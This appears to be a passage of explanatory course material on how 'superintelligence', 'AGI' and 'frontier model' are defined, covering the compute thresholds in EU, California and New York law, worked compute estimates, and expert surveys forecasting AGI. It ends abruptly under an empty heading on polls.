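Even if the abstraction barrier exists, it might not prevent superintelligence. Millions of human-level systems working together at high speed could outperform any human organisation, even if each had only human ideas. This would be what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. But copies of the same model may make the same mistakes, and Genewein and colleagues say it is still unclear how much near-identical systems gain from working together.

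The evidence from 2026 favours the third premise in some fields. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that human experts could not, so human ability does not limit what AI can do there. But computers can check proofs, which removes the evaluation problem in mathematics, and nobody has a similar way to check a plan for reducing crime.

#### How quickly?

Superintelligence could still take decades even if all three premises are true. Suppose the first doubling of some measure of ability takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings will take less than 24 months in total (12 + 6 + 3 + …). If each takes one and a half times as long as the one before, five doublings will take more than 13 years. The outcome depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder.

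Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of the recent acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings in a similar way and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns. But he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could still hit a bottleneck. One year of faster progress is too little to tell whether the acceleration will continue or stall.

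Another weakness of the extrapolation is that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out. Extending that trend leads to a machine that is extraordinarily good at such tasks. To conclude that it would be as good in virtually all domains, one must also assume that the improvement will spread to social skills, judgement and other abilities that are hard to score. That might happen, since a machine that was superb at AI research could perhaps work out how to train those abilities too, but the published figures do not show such a spread.

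### Two mathematical results as a test case

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled two famous questions that people had failed to answer. Both results came from models that the companies had not released.

The first question was about 3-SAT, a puzzle that can be pictured as a panel of on–off switches with a list of conditions such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 12 is on". The task is to find a setting that satisfies every condition, or to show that there isn't one. With 100 switches there are 2^100 possible settings, about a million trillion trillion. Some methods are much better than trying every setting, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for any method, the time needed for the hardest cases keeps doubling each time the panel grows by some fixed number of switches.

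OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in work released on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) gave a separate refutation and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. The exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than the number of variables. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

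The second question, the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, was about shapes. Mathematicians can compare two spaces by asking whether one can be stretched into the other without tearing. A stricter test also requires the match to be smooth, with no creases or corners. The conjecture said that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere on the first test also matches it on the second. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing spaces that pass the first test and fail the second. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that the results fill six papers dated 4 December and that the main one was proved in the proof-checking language Lean.

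These models could be called superintelligent because they did something the best specialists had tried and failed to do. They can also do more than one thing, unlike AlphaFold. Mathematics includes many kinds of problem, and both questions required original ideas. Anyone who answered either question would be famous, and people would readily call them a genius in general, not only at one puzzle.

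Bostrom's definition, however, requires superiority in virtually all domains, and these results come only from mathematics and theoretical computer science. Genewein and colleagues do not count AlphaFold or the Go program AlphaGo as superintelligence because each is superhuman in a single domain. The models behind these results may be much broader than AlphaFold, but they likewise would not qualify unless they were far better than people across that whole range. A general system that excels at proofs but is ordinary at everything else is at most an AGI.

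We can't assume that the models are superhuman in every area of mathematics. Companies announce their successes, but outsiders can't calculate how often a model succeeds without knowing how many problems it attempted. Two results from different models would also be weaker evidence of either model's ability than two results from the same model.

The higher standard in *From AGI to ASI* is harder to apply. To meet it, a machine must be able to beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years. No group that large has ever worked on four-dimensional spheres, so the fact that specialists had not solved the problem does not show that such a group would have failed.

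Results from released models suggest that strength in mathematics does not guarantee strength in other domains. The best score reported on the Remote Labor Index in November was 41.3%, so that model fell short of a human professional on most of the index's freelance projects. The internal models may be better, but nobody has published a test of them across many domains.

These systems showed superhuman ability at some problems in mathematics, which is a significant achievement. It also matters for safety, because a system does not have to be better than people at everything to do something dangerous that nobody else can do. For example, a machine that was superhuman only at finding weaknesses in software could cause enormous damage without being a superintelligence.

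### How companies use the word

Several companies now use "superintelligence" for a team, a product or a goal. Their meanings differ from Bostrom's and from one another's.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and helped found Safe Superintelligence. In its opening statement, the new company promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, and no distractions from "management overhead or product cycles". By February 2025 investors valued the company at $30 billion, although it had no product. The company did not define superintelligence in the statement, but its plan to release nothing else first suggests that it meant a machine well beyond current models, as Bostrom does.

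Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In a letter that July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence", which would know its users well and help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with using superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. The word "personal" describes whom the system serves. The letter set no required level of ability, so an assistant with a good memory and access to its user's calendar could fit most of the description.

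Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in November 2025. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, described the aim as "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that serves people and stays within limits. He wanted it to focus on particular problems, with medical diagnosis as an early example. Under Bostrom's definition, a system that diagnosed diseases better than every doctor would be superhuman narrow AI. Suleyman wants the limits because he considers a fully general and autonomous system too hard to control. They also mean Microsoft could achieve much of its stated goal without building what most researchers call a superintelligence.

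The word is now also used for ordinary AI. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* (November 2026), citing CNBC, reports that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk used "superintelligence" in place of "AI" when they presented their companies' third-quarter results. The US executive branch had adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in September. A company that follows this usage can say it sells superintelligence today, which would be false in Bostrom's sense.

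The researchers who adopted the term "AGI" in the early 2000s expected AGI to become superintelligence later. Agüera y Arcas observed that many people now say "AGI" when they mean what he would call artificial superintelligence (ASI). El Louadi and Ben Romdhane complain that writers use "AGI", "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably.

One reason is probably that definitions of AGI have become more demanding as models have improved. A machine that met the strictest definition, and could also work at a computer's speed and run in a million copies, would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence or come very close. Someone who uses "AGI" in this strict sense can consistently say that it does not exist yet, even while a colleague who uses it to mean median human ability says that it does.

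## Frontier models

Unlike "AGI", "frontier model" by definition refers to different systems at different times. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for an international summit in 2023, gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, and the 2023 versions of those models are now far behind the best. A claim such as "frontier models can't do this" is therefore incomplete without a date.

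The term also has legal consequences. Under laws in California and New York, what a developer must publish and report depends on whether its model counts as a frontier model.

### Definitions by rank and by danger

The term "frontier model" became common in 2023. An early paper on testing models for extreme risks used it for models that were close to or above the average ability of the most capable existing models and differed from them in scale, design or mix of abilities. The second condition is presumably meant to exclude near-copies of tested models, which need less testing.

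*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) instead defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Examples of such abilities include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control.

The word "could" extends the definition to models without proven dangerous abilities. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any model then in use had such abilities. But nobody could reliably predict which model would be the first, so they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might have them. Rules that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would come too late to govern how developers trained those models.

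Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the industry body Frontier Model Forum. The Forum defined frontier models, in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, as large, versatile models whose abilities go beyond those of "the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this covers only a model that surpasses the existing ones, and only until its release, when it becomes an existing model itself.

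The definition in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), written for the meeting at Bletchley Park that autumn, avoids this problem by requiring a model to "match or exceed" today's most advanced models. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union broadened the definition to include some narrow AI that could cause harm, in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

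The Frontier Model Forum has since revised its definition. *Our mission* now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Suppose model A came out in January 2025 and scores 60 on the relevant tests, B came out in January 2026 and scores 80, and C came out in June 2026 and scores 70. In July 2026, B and C are both frontier models because they both beat A, the only one that has been out for a year. In January 2027, C loses the label because B has now been out for a year and scores higher. The Forum chose a broad definition so that companies slightly behind the leader could still take part.

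Whether a model counts as a frontier model can depend on whether the term is defined by rank or by danger. Suppose thorough testing has shown that the best general-purpose model in the world can't do serious harm. It would be a frontier model only under the definition based on rank. Now suppose a general-purpose model two years behind the best can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. Its danger would make it a frontier model, though a definition based on rank would usually exclude it.

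A definition by danger suits a law that aims to protect the public, but someone must assess a model's dangers before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that some of its contributors preferred a definition by rank for this reason. A model's danger also changes over time, because it depends on how well people can defend themselves. A model that is very good at finding flaws in widely used software becomes less dangerous once engineers have fixed those flaws.

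### Foundation, general-purpose and generative models

Each of these terms describes something other than rank or danger:

- *Foundation model* describes how people make and reuse a model, by training it on broad data and then adapting it.
- A *general-purpose AI model* is a category in the EU's AI Act. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, requires "significant generality" and competent performance on a wide range of distinct tasks.
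- *Generative AI* describes the output, which is new content such as text, pictures or music.

Some systems fit one label and not the others.

| System | Foundation model | General-purpose AI model | Generative AI | Frontier model in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a Google language model from 2018 | Yes | No | No | No |
| A model that only composes music | No | No | Yes | No |
| A small chatbot that runs on a laptop | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
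| AlphaFold | No | No | Usually no | Only if the definition includes specialised domains |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

BERT learned by filling in words that its developers had removed from a huge collection of text. Developers can adapt it to sort customer reviews or match web searches to pages, but it can't hold a conversation.

AlphaFold qualifies as frontier AI only under broad definitions, such as the one in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

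Every well-known general-purpose system is also a foundation model. The EU's definition allows for exceptions, because it gives training on large amounts of data as an example, not a requirement. But so far, developers have achieved this kind of generality only by training on broad data.

Picture generators are a borderline case. The Stanford researchers who introduced the term "foundation model" gave DALL-E as an example, while the UK's discussion paper treats its successor DALL·E 3 as powerful narrow AI. Both choices are reasonable because DALL-E learned from a broad collection of pictures and captions and can be used for anything from book covers to furniture design, but it produces only pictures.

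### The legal definitions

The EU's AI Act regulates the most advanced models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" rather than "frontier" models. Under Article 51, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model enters this category if it has "high impact capabilities" according to suitable technical tests, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

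Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer can contest this presumption by showing that the model's actual capabilities do not present a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so in practice the threshold determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists factors the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data.

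The EU has a second, lower threshold for general-purpose models as a whole, which Tech Jacks Solutions puts at 10^23 operations for models that can generate language. Developers of these models have duties on transparency, documentation and copyright, but not the extra duties that come with systemic risk.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that only forecasts weather would therefore not be a frontier model under the law, even if its training took 10^27 operations.

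Anyone who trains or starts training a frontier model is a "frontier developer". A start-up with revenue of $50 million that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish a basic report when it releases the model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments. A bank with revenue of $50 billion and a small in-house chatbot has none of these duties.

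These numbers were partly the result of bargaining. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removing from the bill foundation models that fell below the compute threshold.

New York's RAISE Act now uses almost the same definitions. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The Governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The duties that depend on New York's definition of a frontier model don't apply until then.

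The federal government took a different approach in June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) uses the term "covered frontier model" but sets no compute threshold. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations and to decide what score makes a model "covered". The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, determines which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section covering it authorises mandatory licensing.

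| Rule | Label | Main test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | In force |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | Foundation model above 10^26 operations | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier model | Foundation model above 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
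| US order of June 2026 | Covered frontier model | Classified test of cyber ability | In force, but access is voluntary |

The federal definition of a frontier model is based on danger, but only the danger of hacking. A model that was superb at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also doesn't require a model to be general, so a specialised hacking tool apparently could qualify.

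### A worked example

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, using a common rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

- C is the number of operations.
- *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that represent the strengths of the connections in the network.
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. A token is a word or part of a word.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. The network needs about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. The training procedure needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

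For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is more than three times the EU threshold but only 36% of California's. The EU would presume that the model poses a systemic risk, but California would not classify it as a frontier model, however rich its developer was. The calculation can't show whether the model is a covered frontier model under the federal order.

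With the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold. It could also reach the threshold with another 6.4 × 10^25 operations after the first training run, because California counts fine-tuning and other substantial changes to the model. That would have been unusual in 2023, when the vast majority of compute went into the first phase of training, according to the UK's discussion paper. Developers now rely much more on later training, which the World Internet Conference credits with significant gains in ability.

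For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule should count only the parameters used. Training a trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on the same 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10^24 operations. This is below the EU threshold, even though the model has more parameters than the first one.

Students may also confuse the total number of operations with a computer's speed, because people use the abbreviation "FLOPS" for both. The laws use the total. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to do 10^25 operations, while 10,000 such chips working perfectly together would take less than 12 days.

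### What compute thresholds miss

If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could have an equally capable successor in early 2029 that took fewer than 10^25. The successor would fall below both the California and EU thresholds but pose much the same risks.

An earlier law had a similar problem. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes how the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, starting with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade because computers improved quickly.

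They had to raise that threshold, but it is less clear which way an AI threshold should move. It should rise as developers use more compute if the aim is to cover the most advanced models, but fall as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to cover dangerous ones. California's law reflects both aims. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates each year so that "frontier model" keeps applying to models at the frontier, which suggests raising the number. But the legislature also found that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and said they might need further legislation.

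In distillation, a developer uses the answers of a large model to train a much smaller one, which can have similar abilities. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly one four-hundredth of California's threshold. That figure excludes the compute that went into the large model.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally tried to deal with this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, so $5 million would have bought about 5 × 10^24. The clause would have covered some fairly large distilled models but not the one in the example, which would have cost about $240,000. Legislators removed the clause in the 2026 amendment.

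**Improvements after training.** Many current models give better answers if they spend longer reasoning. For example, GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness did better on ARC-AGI-3 at a higher reasoning setting, although its training compute was the same. Users can also improve a model by connecting it to a web browser or writing software that helps it plan. The UK's discussion paper pointed out that such improvements need little compute, so many people can make them after a model is released.

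**Unreleased models.** Developers can count the operations for an internal model as easily as for a public one, but duties that depend on release leave internal models out. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model, for example, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Internal models can be the most capable, as the mathematical results of autumn 2026 showed. California goes further than the EU by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally.

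A compute threshold can also cover mediocre models, since a developer might use 2 × 10^25 operations inefficiently. The EU lets that developer contest the presumption, but California's definition has no such exception.

### Why lawmakers still use them

Laws use training compute to identify frontier models mainly so that developers can know before training whether the rules apply to them. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they know roughly how many operations they will need, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. If a law depended only on a finished model's abilities, developers wouldn't know in advance which precautions to take. The EU's lawmakers also relied on the fact that developers plan their compute in advance, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

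Anderljung and colleagues give other reasons for using a compute threshold. It is simple and objective, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Compute is also expensive, so a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can usually afford to comply with safety rules. A university researcher with a small model can see immediately that the law doesn't apply. California asks its officials to consider similar advantages when they review the definitions, and prefers tests that someone other than the developer can verify.

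The obvious alternative is to test what models can do, which is closer to what lawmakers care about. But a developer can only run the full tests after training at least part of the model. If the tests are public, developers can train their models to do well or badly on them. If they are secret, as under the June order, developers have to ask the government whether a model qualifies, and the public can't check the answer.

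A sensible compromise is to use compute to decide which models need a closer look, and then use tests to decide which of those need strict rules. The EU's system is similar. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls the threshold "initial" and says officials should adjust it over time and supplement it with benchmarks. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering a threshold by formula as training becomes more efficient, just as governments adjust some sums of money for inflation. The compromise still misses a dangerous model trained with little compute, unless officials have the power to designate it and somebody notices it in time.

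### Objections to the word "frontier"

One objection to the word "frontier" is that it flatters the companies it describes. A frontier is where explorers go, so a "frontier lab" sounds braver and more important than a "large AI company". The companies also helped to choose the word. In 2023, the Frontier Model Forum limited membership to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models "as defined by the Forum", which made membership a mark of status. *Frontier AI Regulation* had several contributors who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

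Another objection is that the image is colonial. In American history, the frontier was the edge of European settlement, and settlers often described the land beyond it as empty, although other people lived there. Applied to AI, the image can suggest that whatever lies ahead belongs to whoever arrives first, and it can distract from the writers and artists whose work developers use to train models.

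These are reasonable concerns, because metaphors can influence policy. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* argues that even seemingly neutral terms draw policymakers' attention to some features of a technology and away from others.

Economists also use "frontier" as a technical term for the best results anyone can achieve with given resources, with no reference to land or settlers. In law, the label is not much of a compliment, because it brings paperwork and possible fines, and a company might well prefer to avoid it. Changing the word would also not settle the hard question of which models to regulate.

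A course should teach the term "frontier model" and mention the objections to it. EU lawmakers have managed without the term, but anyone who wants to understand the laws in California and New York has to learn it. The course can say "most capable models" where the legal definition doesn't matter.

### Frontier, AGI and danger

A model can be at the frontier without being close to AGI. The UK's discussion paper called the best models of 2023 "frontier AI" while reporting that agents built on them often got stuck in loops and failed at most tasks. Being at the frontier meant only that no other models were better. A legal label is even weaker evidence that a model is general. A threshold of 10^26 operations measures the computation used to train a model, and a classified test of hacking doesn't cover unrelated abilities such as writing a sonnet or planning a holiday.

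A system can also be dangerous without being a frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers set a narrow drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. The system was not general-purpose, so it falls outside most definitions of a frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues exclude such systems from theirs because developers can usually foresee the harm and more specific laws can deal with it. The UK government, however, warned in 2023 that nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be.

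## How the choice of definition changes forecasts, polls and contracts

In November 2026, the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) cited experts as saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Six months earlier, the median expert on a large forecasting panel had expected AGI, which requires less capability, to arrive in about 2050.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, since "as soon as" refers to an early possibility and a median is a midpoint. The experts may have been different people, and some may have changed their minds over the summer. But the panel also used a very strict definition of AGI, and a looser one would probably have led to an earlier date.

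### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences answered a survey about the future of AI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked random groups of them two versions of one question, about when machines will outperform people at everything:

- *High-level machine intelligence* exists once "unaided machines" can do every task "better and more cheaply" than people can.
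- *Full automation of labor* exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers.

In both versions, respondents were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the version about tasks and 774 answered the version about occupations. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance, along with results from two earlier surveys.

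| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

It is strange that the date for occupations is later than the date for tasks. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, such as examining patients, operating and writing notes, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do the surgeon's job too.

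The gap also appeared in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original report on that year's survey of 352 respondents, put full automation of labour 122 years away.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap, but they point to two differences between the versions. Only the version about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well lead people to choose a later date.

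Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two more explanations in the preprint of the same paper. Respondents may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. They may also have given the date when they expected employers to replace people, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

Specialists have made similar mistakes when describing the survey. In their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, a reading the survey's instructions ruled out. They also describe the version about tasks as being about machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human, a much lower standard that comes from an older survey. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* changes "better and more cheaply"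 to "better or more cheaply", which, taken literally, would include a machine that did every task badly but at very low cost. If specialists make these mistakes, busy respondents probably did too.

Because the groups were random, the 69-year gap must come mainly from the questions, not the respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was among about 20,000 researchers invited, but declined because some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Only about one in seven of those invited took part. If sceptics like Dietterich stayed away, both dates could be too early, but that would not explain the gap between them.

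Each group may have given a sensible answer to the question as it understood it, so the survey does not show that one group reasoned worse than the other. It also does not show that the word "AGI" confuses people, because neither version used it.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of the milestone, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen by fixed years. For the version about tasks, the midpoint was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second, although the definition was identical.

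Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found evidence that people have reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations. He combined the two sets of answers and got a median of 2073. Combining them prevents writers from picking whichever date suits them, but it assumes that both groups were forecasting the same event, which is in doubt. He also suggests, more convincingly, replacing the single year with two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, so that readers can see how uncertain the forecast is.

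All these dates are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. An OpenAI model solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, though by less than the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

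### What today's forecasters are predicting

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It asked them about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition. An AGI must be a commercially available system that:

- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job;
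- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this very demanding, since a system that met the standard in every office job except tax law would not qualify. The definition is also hard to summarise. A footnote in the same article describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the top human but no longer requires success in every occupation.

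The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the 2050 figure doesn't mean that experts see a 50% chance of AGI by then. Multiplying by the 80% gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years. This is a rough calculation, since it combines the medians of separate answers.

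The same experts thought that by 2030 AI would probably be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. Superforecasters said 2028. So one panel gave dates 20 years apart for two impressive achievements, and the same article could support a headline with an early date or a late one.

Other forecasts use quite different milestones.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
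|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report 2026* | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | A system passes a fixed set of tests | About 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | A system beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation at a limited cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
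| Ajeya Cotra's model, 2020 | AI changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did | About 2050; around 2030 in later updates by others |

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, hosts a weaker and a stronger question about AGI. The weaker one requires a system to pass a conversation test, solve language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The stronger one requires it to pass a much tougher two-hour conversation test, score well in many academic subjects, solve difficult programming problems and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and that even forecasts for questions involving robots have moved much closer.

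A forecasting site has to define AGI by conditions that somebody can check, so that it can decide who was right. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes its forecast dates earlier than those in surveys, because a fixed set of tests is easier to meet than a broad definition. But the definitions don't rank neatly from weak to strong, because a system could outperform every accountant and lawyer yet be unable to assemble a model car, or assemble the car yet be a poor accountant.

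Some forecasts that people treat as AGI forecasts don't require a single general system. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports on a 2019 survey of researchers, requires machines to be "collectively able" to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A thousand narrow systems could together meet this definition. The 2023 survey's phrase "unaided machines" also allows this.

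Changing what a milestone requires can also move a forecast. Kokotajlo leads a group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why his date for the "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the reason was new evidence that AI could handle increasingly long software tasks. But Kokotajlo, impressed by a new model, also lowered his estimate of how long those tasks would have to be before AI could replace a company's engineers, from three years of human work to one. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, as he now estimates, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. A reader who saw only the two dates might think the whole change came from faster progress.

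A forecast is hardest to use when it doesn't define its terms. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score the prediction "AGI 2027", the last of nine in the latest *State of AI Report* by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report usefully scores its own earlier predictions, and rated two of last year's ten right, five partly right and three wrong. It requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but that rule can't help with "AGI 2027", which has no conditions. In a year's time, a supporter and a critic could look at the same model, the best available, and disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

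### Two forecasters who agree

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that people often treat as one. First a laboratory has a system with a given ability, then people use it widely, and then it measurably changes society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

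Suppose Maya, an AI researcher, says that AGI will arrive in 2030, while Tom, an economist, says 2045. A colleague asks each to predict when three events will happen, without using the word "AGI".

| Event | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory has a system that does 90% of desk tasks as well as the median worker | 2030 | 2030 |
| Half of large companies use such a system for most of their desk work | 2037 | 2037 |
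| National statistics show a large effect on jobs or productivity | 2045 | 2045 |

Maya and Tom agree about everything in the table. Maya uses "AGI" for the first event and Tom uses it for the third.

A government minister who heard only "2030" and "2045" might average them and plan for 2037 or 2038, which would be a bad plan for almost any purpose. Security officials need to be ready when the ability first exists, because a dangerous system can cause harm before it is widely used. Officials who deal with unemployment have longer and can watch what happens to jobs. The minister could see this difference in the table, but not in the average.

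The gaps between the rows are uncertain too. Sarma and colleagues note that US factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Tom could be wrong about the second and third events even if both forecasters are right about the first.

Suppose a third forecaster, Priya, gives 2040 for the first event. She and Maya disagree about AI itself, so defining the terms more carefully won't settle their disagreement. Sarma and colleagues say this kind of disagreement is common, even among people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data. In the 2023 survey, researchers who were given the same definition also disagreed widely. Adamczewski's figures show a median of 30% among those who gave the chance of machines doing every task within 20 years, but 15% of them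 gave 4% or less and another 15% gave 75% or more.

Forecasters' accuracy so far doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted that year's progress about as well as people who expected it later.

Forecasters who give different dates can therefore test whether they disagree only about the definition by adopting the same one and forecasting again. If their dates still differ, they can look for another reason, such as different views about how quickly companies will adopt AI.

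### What polls about superintelligence can show

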